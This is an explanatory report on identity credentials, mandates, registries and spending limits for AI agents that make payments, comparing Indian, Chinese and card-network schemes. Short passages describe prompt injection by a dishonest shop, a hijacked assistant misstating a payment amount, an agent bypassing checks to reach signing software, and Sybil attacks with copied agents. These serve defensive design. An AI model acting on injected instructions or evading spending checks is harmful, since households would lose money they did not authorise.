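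Any limit that applies "per agent" depends on what counts as one agent. If every copy counted as a separate agent, an assistant with a $100 limit could make 17 copies of itself and raise the total limit to $1,800. Suspending an agent would achieve little if a copy with the same aims could carry on under another name.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, much as a bank's identity checks tie a payment to a person. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting entity with stable goals. They argue that the law will need both, because a careful owner often cannot foresee or prevent what an agent does.

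Thin identity is mostly enough for a spending limit. If all the copies of an agent spend from one household's budget, the bank doesn't need to know how many there are. Thick identity matters more when a bank wants to raise a limit because an agent has behaved well, since the software that earned the good record may not be what spends the money.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI agents would run. Each company would have a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything an agent did with that key as the company's own act. The agent in charge could give others narrower permissions. In the internet example, one copy could inspect the network settings but not change them, and another could approve purchases of up to $100. A bank would check the permission without having to decide whether the two copies were the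 same agent.

A public registry would record who owns each company and which public keys belong to it. It could also list what each agent may do for the company: the assets it may deal in, the markets it may enter, the largest commitment it may make (say, $10,000) and the date its authority ends. A shop would not normally learn the owner's name, just as it relies on the issuing bank to know who holds a card. Investigators could obtain the name if something went wrong.

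The registry would solve much of the thin problem, but one person might register hundreds of companies. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this, but that depends on the amounts. If registration cost $50 and gave a new company a limit of $100 a week, a fraudster could recover the fee in the first week. A safer rule would cap the total limit across all the companies one person owns. The registry's ownership records would make this possible.

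Their solution to the thick problem is more speculative. They predict that an agent in charge of a company would avoid sharing control with agents whose goals differed from its own, because those agents could spend the money it needed. Companies that did share control this way would run out of money, and the survivors would act like single agents with consistent goals. This argument is based on economic incentives and has not yet been tested with real companies run by agents.

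### Five checks on an agent

Gong divides "know your agent" into five checks: identity, capability, authority, provenance and recourse. Identity covers who operates the agent and which legal person stands behind it. Capability covers what the agent can technically do, which model and tools it uses, and how it performed in tests. Authority covers what its principal permits, such as which shops it may use and how much it may spend.

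Gong insists on separating capability from authority, since an agent may be able to do things its principal has not allowed, or may do an authorised task badly. Including test records under capability partly fills the gap in the payment industry's shorter lists, which omit whether the agent can do the job.

Provenance is the evidence of which instruction, model version, data and tools led to an action. Suppose the assistant spends $140 on onions. Its mandate would show that the household allowed the purchase, but only a provenance record could show that the assistant had misread a recipe. Gong proposes keeping the mandate, price quote, payment and delivery receipt in one "evidence envelope", but notes that no common standard for such records has emerged.

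Recourse means that someone can pause the agent, dispute what it did or put the damage right. Gong would repeat the checks over time, because an agent can change its model or tools after a firm has approved it. A bank may also need to recheck a human customer whose circumstances change, but a software update can in effect make an agent a different customer overnight.

### One credential, field by field

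Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a credential for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. A person issues a certificate to each agent. With the subscripts simplified, it has this form:

cert(*A*) = ⟨ver, id(*A*), pk, xid, *C*, *h*(*π*), *α*, chains, created, expires, *σ*⟩

Two of these fields use a hash, a short string that software calculates from a longer piece of data. Changing even one letter of the data gives a different hash, so the hash can be used to identify the data. The last column shows invented values for the grocery assistant's certificate.

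| Symbol | Meaning | For the grocery assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ver | Version of the certificate format | 1.0 |
| id(*A*) | The agent's identifier, a hash of its public key | A long string of letters and digits |
| pk | The agent's public key | Lets a shop check the assistant's signatures |
| xid | The owner's public key | Lets a shop check the household's signature |
| *C* | What the agent may do | Make payments, but not negotiate |
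| *h*(*π*) | Hash of the full policy, *π* | Fingerprint of the rules naming three shops and $150 a week |
| *α* | Most the agent may move in one transaction without approval, for each currency | $80 |
| chains | Blockchains on which it may pay | One named blockchain |
| created, expires | Start and end dates | 1 May to 30 June |
| *σ* | The owner's signature over the other fields | Made with the household's secret key |

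When the assistant orders $62 of groceries, the shop uses the household's public key to check the signature. If anyone had changed the $80 to $800, the check would fail. The shop also confirms that the certificate has not expired and that it covers payments. If the shop wants to see the detailed rules, the assistant can send the policy, and the shop can check that its hash matches the one in the certificate.

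Anyone with a copy of the certificate could pass all these tests. The shop therefore also needs the assistant to sign something new, such as the order, with the secret key that matches its public key.

The certificate shows that whoever holds the household's key authorised the assistant. It doesn't show that the key belongs to a real household, because anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a certificate with them. Wang's design relies on the person checking the certificate already knowing and trusting the owner's key. A stranger would need someone else to vouch for the key, such as a bank that has verified the household.

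The shop also can't tell from the certificate how much the assistant has already spent this week. It can enforce the $80 limit on one payment, but the $150 weekly limit requires a running total across all three shops. Only the household's bank or wallet, which handles every payment, can keep that total.

Showing an agent's limits to a seller also has a drawback, because a seller who sees that the agent may spend $500 might ask for $500. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) suggests using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The agent could prove that its owner had authorised at least the purchase price while keeping the actual limit private.

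Acharya also argues that a thief who stole an agent's key would gain no authority without the owner's signed credential. This protection is probably weaker than it sounds, because an agent has to present its credential to use it, so a thief who could get at the key could often find a copy of the credential too.

### Copies and cancelled credentials

Wang's system also covers agents that create other agents. The software reserves each new agent's allowance from its parent's remaining budget and deducts whatever the new agent spends from that budget. If the grocery assistant had $79 left for the week and gave five helpers $15 each, it would have $4 left. The household could lose no more than $79, however many helpers there were.

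However, the owner has to sign a certificate for every new agent, so an assistant that used 17 helpers would need 17 signatures. Arbel and colleagues would let the agent in charge issue permissions itself, which is much faster but gives a hijacked agent more freedom. A shared budget would limit the financial damage either way.

An owner may need to cancel a certificate before it expires, perhaps because someone has stolen the agent's key. In Acharya's design, the owner records the cancellation in a public list, and anyone who receives the certificate checks the list before accepting it. This fails if a shop skips the check to save time. A short expiry period still gives some protection, because a thief could use a one-day certificate for at most a day.

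In Wang's design, the owner can instead freeze the agent, and the signing software then stops signing anything for it. This doesn't depend on the shops, but it cannot undo what the agent has already done. If the household froze its assistant at noon, a payment signed at 11:59 could still go through. The freeze also wouldn't affect money already in escrow (held by a third party until delivery) or any permission the agent had already given someone else to withdraw money. The household would have to cancel the escrow and the permission separately.

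### Mandates in Google's payment protocol

A certificate gives an agent general authority, but a shop and a bank may also want proof that the authority covers a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof with signed mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate records what the agent is buying, and a linked payment mandate covers how it pays. Each mandate has a matching receipt.

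FARIGATE, the documentation for a tool that checks agents' payments, explains that both mandates can be open or closed. An open mandate lets the household give permission in advance, for example by authorising the assistant's key to buy groceries from the three shops for up to $80 an order. Once the assistant has chosen a basket, it uses that key to sign closed mandates for the exact items and the $62 payment. A bank can then trace the payment through the assistant's signature to the household's.

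The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), Google's standard for shopping through agents, requires the checkout mandate to include the full terms of the sale and the shop's signature. The buyer's side then signs the whole package, so neither side can change the price afterwards without invalidating a signature. According to UCP, the checkout mandate "protects the business" and the payment mandate "protects funds".

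These records would be useful in a dispute. If the household denied ordering the groceries, the shop could produce the mandate that authorised them. If the shop delivered the wrong goods, the household could produce the terms the shop had signed. A mandate also lets a bank trace the payment back to an instruction. Davidovic and Tourpe think payment law may need a broader idea of authorisation before that is enough, and who would bear the loss is a separate question.

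According to Eco, a payments company, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies an agent by adding a signed statement of its identity to the messages the agent sends to a website. AP2 does not establish who the agent is, so a shop might use Visa's protocol to recognise the assistant and AP2 to confirm what the household allowed.

The standards are still changing. An earlier version of AP2 had three main types of mandate, including one for purchases made while the user was absent. According to Mao and colleagues, AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. A bank that graded agents by their credentials might have to accept several formats and decide which are equivalent.

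### Public registries

An agent with no well-known company behind it could list itself in a public registry. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for such registries on the Ethereum blockchain. It covers an agent's identity, feedback from those who have dealt with it, and third-party checks of its claims. A shop could look up an unfamiliar agent in the registry before accepting its order.

So far these registries contain little that a shop could rely on. Gong cites a study by Xiong and colleagues that found many entries were placeholders rather than active agents. Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little activity, with the fuller evidence concentrated in a small group of agents. Feedback is also easy to fake if one person can register both an agent and the customers who review it.

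The registry that Arbel and colleagues propose would provide very different evidence from an open registry. It would require an identifiable human owner, and the state, or a body the state chose, would guarantee the records. It would also cost more and exclude some honest developers. An open registry might still be good enough for the lowest tier, provided that the spending limit did not depend on the registry's feedback.

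### Why a fixed rule should enforce the limit

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers: intent, authorisation and settlement. In the intent layer, the model works out that a household needs milk, compares prices and produces a request to pay a particular shop $62. In the authorisation layer, ordinary software compares the request with the mandate and approves it, refuses it or sends it back for the agent to revise. In the settlement layer, a card network or another payment system moves the money without reinterpreting the request. Davidovic and Tourpe place AP2 and ERC-8004 in the authorisation layer.

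The software that adds $62 to $71 never reads a dishonest shop's web page, so nothing written there can affect the sum. Telling the model to spend no more than $150 a week would be simpler, but the shop could try to override that instruction through prompt injection. If the model resisted each attempt 99% of the time, a fraudster who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

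Developers can make a model's answers more predictable, but Davidovic and Tourpe say this is not enough, because authorising each transaction needs a result that anyone can reproduce and interpret legally. They would still let a fraud-detection model inform the authorisation layer, so long as fixed rules made the final decision. The people who choose those rules could choose bad ones.

Wang shows what the authorisation layer might check. His software looks at the payment's size, time of day, recipient, blockchain and transaction type. It can also check that enough money would remain in the account, compare the agent's spending with daily, weekly and monthly budgets, and require a person to review an agent's first payment. A request that no policy permits goes to the owner for approval.

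A fixed rule can still fail if the agent controls the information the rule uses. A hijacked assistant might describe a payment as $62 while asking the software to sign one for $620. Wang's software therefore reads the amount and recipient from the transaction itself. If it cannot read a transaction, it sends it to the owner for review.

Simultaneous orders can cause a different error. Suppose two copies of the assistant each send a $62 order at the same moment. If the software compared both orders with the $71 already spent, it would approve both, and the week's total would reach $195. Wang's software reserves the money for the first order as part of the check, so the second order would exceed the budget.

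All of this depends on the agent having no other way to spend. Wang acknowledges that the protection disappears if an agent can bypass the checks and reach the signing software, just as someone with a borrowed bank password could get round a mandate.

The rule can enforce only what someone has expressed as a number, a date or a list. Gong would keep the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work if the rest of the system fails. Gong would handle questions of judgement separately and have a person decide the doubtful cases.

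### What each kind of evidence could prove

A bank that set tiers for agents would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The table lists the kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it could prove | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | Nothing about the agent, though the payment may identify an account holder | Whether a person or software placed the order |
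| A key that the agent has used before | The same key signed the earlier orders | Who holds the key, and how many other keys they have |
| An entry in an open registry | Someone published these details for this key | Whether the details are true |
| An operator's signature | A known company recognises the agent as its own | Who the principal is, and what the principal allowed |
| A mandate from a customer whom a bank has verified | A real customer allowed payments of this kind, up to this amount | Whether the agent will buy sensibly |
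| Registration under a verified legal entity | An identifiable person or company stands behind the agent | Whether that owner could pay for a loss |

The order is only approximate because the rows cover different questions. A company registration without a mandate would show whose agent it was, but not whether the company had approved a purchase. For a large payment, a bank might reasonably ask for the last three kinds of evidence together.

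Banks may be able to reuse identity checks that governments have already made. The European Union's digital identity wallets are apps that let people prove who they are with officially recognised credentials. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, a European pilot project, see these wallets as part of the basis for trusting agents. A household could use its wallet to prove its identity once and then sign a mandate for its assistant. A scheme that required a wallet would exclude people who lack the documents to get one.

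No credential proves that an agent will do what its principal wants. Acharya concedes that an agent could still act in undesirable ways within its permitted scope. Arbel and colleagues explain that this is hard to rule out because an agent's behaviour depends on its training, its developer's instructions, its user's request and what it encounters during the task, and nobody fully controls the combination.

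Acharya suggests running agents on secure hardware that can certify which program is running. This would help a bank detect an altered agent, and might let it identify which agents share a model. But an unaltered agent can still make a bad purchase when it reads something its developers did not expect.

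## Which limits on paying agents exist already?

Since October 2025, India's national payment network has had rules for software that pays from a person's bank account. They set the same fixed limits for every device or program. In August 2026, China's payment industry adopted guidelines under which firms should grade agents by risk. Banks and card networks elsewhere are testing agents whose owners set the limits. None of these schemes appears to let an agent earn a higher limit with a good record, as a bank customer sometimes can.

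### Delegating payments to a person in India

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different Indian banks. UPI handled 24.51 billion payments worth 29.82 trillion rupees in August 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (商傳媒, 2026). The average payment was therefore about 1,200 rupees, or $13.

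In August 2024 NPCI introduced UPI Circle, which lets an account holder allow someone else to pay from her account. It was meant partly for people who use cash because they do not manage money through an account of their own. A mother might use it to let her son buy food and bus tickets. Under NPCI's circular *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024), which set the rules, she links him by scanning his QR code or entering his UPI address, then picking his number from her phone's contact list. She cannot type the number in by hand, which probably makes it harder for a fraudster to talk her into linking a stranger.

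She then chooses how much to delegate. Under partial delegation, her son starts a payment and she completes it with her PIN, so UPI's ordinary limits apply. Under full delegation, he can complete payments alone, up to 5,000 rupees ($53) at a time and 15,000 rupees ($158) a month. For the first 24 hours after she links him, he can spend at most 5,000 rupees under either kind of delegation. She can link up to five people, and her app and bank statement show what each person spends.

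The mother can choose a limit below the 15,000-rupee maximum. In BHIM, one of the apps that offer UPI, she sets a monthly limit and an end date between one month and five years away, according to FintechBizNews' *BHIM Goes Live With UPI Circle Full Delegation*. These settings amount to a simple mandate within the bounds NPCI sets.

NPCI later asked for more evidence about people who receive full delegation. *NPCI's UPI Circle Evolution*, by the law firm AMLEGALS, explains that the account holder must now state whether the other person is a relative or an employee. The account holder's payment provider collects details from that person's identity document, such as a passport, and the account holder's bank verifies them. The limits did not change. In a tiered account, showing a passport usually lets a customer hold or move more money, but here it only makes the person eligible for full delegation.

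### Opening the scheme to devices and software

On 8 October 2025 a second NPCI circular extended UPI Circle to devices and software. *UPI on Internet of Things*, by the lawyer Dubey, lists smart watches, televisions and AI-based software profiles among those covered. The limits are the same as for a person with full delegation: 5,000 rupees a payment, 15,000 a month for each device or profile, and 5,000 in total during the first 24 hours.

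Suppose the household with the grocery assistant lived in India. It could link the assistant only if NPCI had approved the software. The household's phone would have to be close to the device being linked, so a thief in another city could not complete the link. The household would confirm its consent with two-factor authentication, which requires two separate proofs of identity. The assistant's payment provider would verify a mobile number with a one-time password and record an identifier for the device or user, which the household's bank would check before every payment.

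The assistant's usual spending would exceed both limits. At about 95 rupees to the dollar, its $62 order would cost about 5,900 rupees, which is over the limit for one payment. Its $150 weekly budget is about 14,200 rupees, so it would use up nearly the whole monthly limit in the first week. Groceries cost less in India, and the limits are high compared with the average UPI payment, but an assistant making average-sized payments could make only 12 a month.

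A shop could get the $62 order past the single-payment limit by splitting it into two payments, though both would count towards the monthly limit.

The first-day rule gives the account holder time to notice a mistake. If a fraudster tricked her into linking his device, he could take only 5,000 rupees in the first 24 hours. Without the rule, he could use up the month's allowance within minutes by making three payments of 5,000 rupees. The rule protects the other 10,000 rupees only if she looks at her phone within a day, because after that he can spend them too.

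The circular also allows agents to pay only merchants, and only within India. Someone who hijacked the grocery assistant could not send the household's money straight to a mule account in a friend's name. They would need their own merchant account, or would have to buy goods and resell them, and either option takes more effort and leaves more evidence.

A household can link up to five devices or software profiles, with a combined spending limit of 75,000 rupees ($791) a month. The UPI app must enforce the five-link maximum. If each app counts only its own links, a customer with two apps might be able to link ten.

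The monthly limit applies to the profile, so any copies of the assistant that paid through it would share the same 15,000 rupees. NPCI also allows only paid software profiles, so opening many of them would cost a fraudster money.

The permission ends if the device or software makes no payments for six months, and participants can withdraw it immediately if they suspect tampering. Dubey describes no conditions for raising an agent's limit, so an assistant that had shopped without error for two years would have the same limit of 15,000 rupees a month as one the household linked yesterday.

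Dubey also doesn't mention any limit on what one product may spend across all its users, which would reduce the losses if many assistants shared a fault. NPCI's power to approve products offers some protection against such faults, because it could refuse software it had not tested. But Dubey notes that NPCI had not made clear which kinds of device it would approve or what technical standards they would have to meet.

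Liability for delegated payments remains with the account holder. Dubey expects disputes about whether a payment exceeded the permission or failed to reflect what the user wanted. The circular requires an online process for handling disputes, and India's existing rules on compensation for failed payments also apply. Those rules would help if a payment broke down halfway, but would not obviously help a household whose assistant had completed an unwanted purchase.

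### Setting money aside with Reserve Pay

NPCI introduced another tool, Reserve Pay, in the same month. The customer approves a maximum amount once, and her bank blocks that sum in her account for a particular merchant. *UPI Reserve Pay*, a guide from the Indian payments company Pine Labs, explains that the merchant can then collect several smaller payments from the blocked sum. The customer can block up to 10,000 rupees ($105). According to the payments company Razorpay, the permission lasts up to 90 days, or until the merchant has collected the full amount.

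Razorpay's documentation includes a demonstration with ChatGPT. The tool suits an agent that returns to the same shop. A household could block 10,000 rupees for a grocer and let its assistant order milk, rice and soap as they ran out. The grocer would know that the money was there. If someone hijacked the assistant, the household could lose at most what remained of the block, and that money would all go to the grocer.

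Reserve Pay therefore caps what an agent can spend between two human approvals, whereas UPI Circle caps what it can spend in a month. If nobody noticed the fault, a faulty assistant with full delegation under UPI Circle could spend about 45,000 rupees over 90 days, because its allowance renews each month. With a single Reserve Pay block, it could spend 10,000 rupees before the household had to approve another.

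However, Razorpay lists no limit on a single payment from the block, so one mistaken order might use all of it. Blocks can also add up. A household with one at each of its three approved shops would have committed 30,000 rupees.

### The Unified Agent Protocol

NPCI has been preparing a fuller scheme, the Unified Agent Protocol. Reuters' *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reported on 1 September that the protocol would let agents make small payments without approval for each one. It would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, according to Apetrei's *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (2026). Customers would set rules for when and how much an agent could pay, and the system would add spending limits, identity checks and a record of each action. NPCI might also change the amount and duration of Reserve Pay blocks for agents.

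Agents would probably start with groceries and other frequent, cheap purchases. NPCI expects them later to respond to sales and discounts, or to invest when a price reaches a level the customer has chosen. An investment could easily cost more than 5,000 rupees, so these later uses seem to need higher limits than present rules allow. Apetrei mentions no schedule of limits for them.

The protocol would include a registry of approved agents and the companies that operate them. It would start with agents on UPI and might later cover cards and bill payments. 商傳媒 points out that the registry would not settle whether the user had consented, how much the agent could spend, or who was responsible for a mistaken purchase. As described, the registry would record that NPCI had approved an agent but would not grade how far to trust it.

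NPCI had planned to launch the protocol at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the industry late the evening before that the launch was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) attributes this account to five people who knew of the plans. NPCI did not yet have the clearance the protocol needs from the Reserve Bank of India. The remaining work concerned user protection, risks and liabilities when an agent misbehaves, and governance standards. Two of the five people expected NPCI to spend a few months on these concerns before asking for approval again.

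The delay suggests that the hard part of such a scheme is deciding what happens after a payment goes wrong. That was mostly what NPCI still had to work out, since it already had spending limits, a way to link software to an account and a bank check on every payment. Agents can already use UPI by other routes. Earlier in 2026, Pine Labs launched its own protocol, which lets an agent pay after a single approval at the start.

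### Risk grades in China

China's Payment and Clearing Association published a convention on agent payments on 24 August 2026, under the guidance of the central bank. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) calls it the country's first industry guidelines on the subject. The convention binds the association's members, which include banks, payment companies and clearing firms.

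In the National Business Daily report *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台*, 张 (2026) writes that members should explore grading each agent as high, medium or low risk. They should consider where the agent's model came from, how the agent identifies itself, what it has permission to do, which software interfaces it calls and how it behaves. NPCI's rules for software deal mainly with identity and authority, while this list also covers behaviour.

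Members must also use transaction limits and other means to stop agents from overspending or moving money without authority. The published accounts of the convention give no amounts and no rule that low-risk agents should have higher limits than high-risk ones, so each firm seems free to choose. A bank could allow low-risk agents 5,000 yuan a day and high-risk ones 200, or set the same limit for all agents and use the grades only to decide which to monitor most closely.

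The convention also divides agent payments into three stages by how much the software decides. In the first stage, an agent only helps a person to pay. In the second, it pays by itself under conditions the user has set in advance, and in the third, it pays by itself under much broader conditions. *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (杜, 2026) reports that a member must notify the association before offering second- or third-stage payments to the public. The member must also test the service and prepare human support, monitoring and a fallback in case something fails. A service in which the customer approves every payment does not require this notice.

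The retailer JD.com has published a finer scale, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from L0, where a person pays, to L5, where software would pay with complete autonomy. JD.com's protocol mainly covers L3, autonomous payment under supervision, and L4, highly autonomous payment. The scale grades how much freedom an agent has, not the strength of the evidence for granting it, so a badly tested program and a well-tested one could both operate at L4.

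These rules already apply to a large market. According to 吴 (2026), in the People's Daily article *智能体支付应用迎来行业自律公约！如何给AI支付立规矩*, Alipay announced in May 2026 that it had completed 300 million agent payments. In July the card network UnionPay and 15 banks announced bank cards for AI agents, and several of the banks have begun issuing them. However, the analyst Wang Pengbo, quoted by 杜, says that most services still only assist with a purchase and that fully autonomous payment is not yet widespread. Alipay's total is therefore weak evidence of how well limits on autonomous agents work.

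### Limits that the owner sets

Card networks have so far concentrated on recognising agents. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risk that agents pose. Agents need to be recognised in order to spend, because a bank's fraud software may otherwise block them as suspected attackers. For example, Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub says in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using a website, is suspicious for a human customer but routine for an agent.

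Daly describes a pilot in which agents pay invoices between companies. The buyer uses software from BILL and the supplier uses the Billtrust platform. When an agent starts a payment, Billtrust uses Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to authenticate it, and BILL then completes the payment. The agent can pay only invoices that the buyer has approved, so the approval determines both the payee and the amount. This restriction is tight even for an $80,000 invoice, because the agent has almost no choice about where the money goes.

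A second pilot gave an agent more discretion. Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, used an agent to manage euros in an account with Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business. The agent could ask to exchange currency when the account needed it. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and checked each request against a mandate Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys could then carry out the trade, pass it to a person for review or refuse it.

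Daly gives no figures from that mandate, but as a hypothetical example, Hyundai Card could let Kinexys exchange up to €1 million automatically, require a person to review anything between €1 million and €5 million, and forbid larger trades. An agent that needed to exchange €3 million would have to wait for someone to review that one trade, not for a promotion to a higher tier. Partial delegation in UPI Circle works similarly, since a person can exceed the special limits if the account holder enters her PIN.

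In this pilot, the principal sets the limit and the bank enforces it. Wang's proposed wallet software for cryptocurrency agents also has the owner set every budget. In India, NPCI sets the ceiling, the account holder can choose a lower limit, and her bank makes the final check. Meta and Stripe themselves arranged the higher credit limits for Meta's shopping agent.

It matters who sets the limit, because some users can judge their risk better than others. Hyundai Card has a treasury department that can work out how much it could afford to lose. A household that wants to stop being asked for approval may simply choose the highest limit offered, and NPCI's ceiling keeps it from putting its life savings at risk that way. But the ceiling also restricts a careful household with an excellent assistant. The average purchase through Meta's agent, at about 19,000 rupees, would be more than an Indian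 agent with full delegation may spend in a month.

### The schemes compared

The table lists what each scheme requires of an agent, or of the person in the original UPI Circle, and what it allows in return.

| Scheme | Evidence required | Limits | Barred functions | Way to a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPI Circle, full delegation to a person | Identity document and stated relationship | 5,000 rupees a payment and 15,000 a month; 5,000 in the first 24 hours | None listed | Account holder approves each payment with her PIN |
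| UPI Circle, device or software | NPCI's approval, linking at close range, and an identifier that the bank checks | The same, for each of up to five devices or profiles | Payments to individuals or abroad | None after the first 24 hours |
| Reserve Pay | Account holder's approval of the block | 10,000 rupees for up to 90 days | Payments to other merchants from the block | None, though she can approve a new block |
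| Unified Agent Protocol (on hold in September 2026) | Entry in a registry of approved agents | Customer's own rules, with built-in limits not yet announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Chinese convention | Model source, identity, permissions and behaviour | Set by each payment firm | Payments beyond the user's authorisation | Not specified, though a lower risk grade could lead to one |
| Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot | Authentication through Visa's protocol | Amount of each approved invoice | Payments without an approved invoice | Buyer approves a larger invoice |
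| Kinexys and Hyundai Card pilot | Verified identity and a signed mandate | Set by Hyundai Card in the mandate | Trades outside the mandate | Human review, or a new mandate |

The Chinese convention comes closest to a graduated scheme because it calls for firms to grade agents by what the firms know about them. It will become one only if firms set different limits for the grades and let agents move between them. India has published exact amounts, but its rules for software set one limit for everyone. The only step comes after 24 hours, regardless of what the bank has learned about the agent.

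A single low limit has advantages at this stage. Nobody has to judge whether one company's assistant is safer than another's, developers have no grade to dispute or manipulate, and customers can remember the figure. A small developer's approved product gets the same allowance as a large company's. But the limit restricts people whose agents could safely handle larger purchases, and this drawback will grow as agents improve.

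NPCI could move towards graduated limits without rebuilding much. Banks already check an identifier at every payment, and the planned registry would connect agents to their operators. With both, NPCI could compare how often customers of different products dispute payments, and set higher limits for products with few disputes. It would still have to decide how much of a product's record to count after its operator replaces the model.

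## How large should an agent's limit be?

A regulator setting the limit on a tiered account has to consider how much honest customers need to spend and how much a criminal could gain within the same limit. Both considerations apply to AI agents, but the criminal's potential gain is harder to judge when one person can run thousands of agents.

### How regulators choose an amount

The World Bank recommends starting with the needs of people who have no account. The regulator finds out what they spend on housing, food, transport and education, how much money they send or receive, and what they could save. It then decides which identity checks to simplify and estimates how much risk of abuse would remain.

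The World Bank gives an example in which people need to spend $80 a week and save $20, and suggests an account that can pay out $500 a month and hold $100. Spending $80 a week comes to about $347 a month, so the monthly limit leaves room for an expensive month. The balance limit is tighter, because someone who saved $20 every week would reach it after five weeks.

With the same margin, the grocery assistant's budget of $150 a week would give a limit of about $940 a month. A bank could work this out without a survey, since it can already see what the household usually spends on groceries.

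Regulators can start estimating the risk from the average size of the payments that banks report as suspicious. The World Bank suggests also counting the reports of payments below 20% of that average. Suppose the average was $5,000 and hardly any reports involved payments under $1,000. A $1,000 cap would then look fairly safe, although banks may be worse at noticing small suspicious payments.

The World Bank also suggests asking the police which payments are generally too small to investigate. A criminal gains little from one payment of that size, but someone who can make thousands of them benefits from knowing that the police are unlikely to look at any. Staying within small limits also takes a person time and patience, whereas software can do it with almost no effort. Evidence about human launderers may therefore make a low limit look safer for agents than it is.

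### The most that can be lost

A rough formula illustrates how the limit, the number of credentials and the speed of detection combine. If one party controls *N* credentials, each with a limit of *L* per period, and can use them for *T* periods before someone stops it, the most it can take is about

*N* × *L* × *T*

The first two numbers come from India's rules for devices and software, which allow five links with a limit of 15,000 rupees a month each. A thief who took over all five could spend 75,000 rupees in one month, or 225,000 rupees (about $2,370) if nobody noticed for three months. If the links were new and the account holder noticed within a day, the first-day limit would keep her loss to 25,000 rupees.

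If the monthly limits reset with the calendar, a thief could use January's allowance on 31 January and February's the next day, taking 150,000 rupees in all. A limit on spending in any 30 days would prevent this.

Faster detection can justify a higher limit. A household that discovers a theft within a week could lose $200 with a $200 weekly limit, the same amount it could lose with a $50 weekly limit if discovery took four weeks. The World Bank similarly suggests that closer monitoring of people's accounts may allow regulators to raise a cap that is too low to be useful. For an agent, an alert on the owner's phone after every purchase might be enough monitoring.

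How soon anyone notices a theft also depends on how closely people supervise the agent. Mao and colleagues distinguish supervised agents, which make approved kinds of payment while a person decides the exceptions, from delegated agents, whose work people review only periodically. With a delegated agent, a theft can continue until the next review. Some payments, including many in cryptocurrency, are irreversible, so discovering a theft prevents further losses but does not recover the money already taken.

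A provider has to consider how many households the same fault could affect. The law firm Khaitan & Co notes that India's scheme will first open software profiles to a limited group of users, and expand after the system has proved itself. A group of 10,000 users with five links each could lose at most 750 million rupees (about $7.9 million) in a month. Restricting the number of users therefore caps the total loss while the software is new, even if the limit on each agent turns out to be too high.

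### When abuse stops paying

A limit can also deter abuse by making a credential worth less to a criminal than it costs to obtain. Suppose a fraudster buys goods through agents and resells them, keeping a share *k* of what the agents spend. If each credential costs him *c*, abuse stops paying when

*k* × *L* × *T* < *c*

If a fraudster keeps half of the money he takes and has two weeks before he is detected, he earns one week's limit from each credential. If a credential costs $5, the limit would have to be $5 a week or less to deter him, which is far too little for groceries.

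The right limit depends partly on whose money the agents are spending. A man who links 10,000 agents to his own bank account to shop for him is spending only his own money. He gains from having many credentials if each comes with something extra, such as a small line of credit or a separate spending limit he could use to launder money. Credit is a realistic case, since Meta has already had to arrange higher credit limits for its shopping agent.

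Suppose a provider lets every new agent spend $20 a week on credit. Under the same assumptions, the fraudster earns $20 from each credential and pays $5 for it, a profit of $15. If he spends $3,000 on software to register and run the agents, he recovers that cost with the first 200 agents. With 10,000 agents he makes $147,000 and the provider loses $400,000, although no agent has spent more than $40.

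Lowering the limit to $10 would halve the provider's maximum loss, but the fraudster would still make $5 on each credential. Whether the limit deters fraud doesn't depend on the number of credentials. If one is profitable, a fraudster who can get more at the same price has an incentive to do so.

### Why copying makes a Sybil attack easier

The fraudster in this example is attempting a Sybil attack. People can attempt one too by opening limited accounts with several providers, which Ghana's rules allowed.

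For a person, though, each extra account usually takes more work than the last. The first few may need only a visit to another provider. After that, she may need a stolen document, a different face for the photograph, or someone willing to lend a name.

A fraudster can copy an agent in seconds and give each copy its own key. The copies have no faces to compare, and they can all spend in the same hour, before anyone has investigated the first complaint. They can also have different buying habits, such as nappies every week for one and cat food for another, which would make it harder for a provider to find them by looking for unusual spending.

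A provider could make the attack more expensive by charging for each credential. A $25 fee would make the attack unprofitable at a $20 credit limit, but honest users would pay it too. A refundable deposit would cost them less, since they would only lose the use of the money temporarily. It could still keep out a hobbyist who wanted to try several agents, and it would have to rise with the limit.

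### A limit for each principal

The alternative is to set one limit for each principal, which all of that principal's agents share. If a household may spend $150 a week through agents, its agents can spend at most $300 in two weeks, whether it uses one assistant or 10,000 copies. *N* in the formula then counts principals instead of agents.

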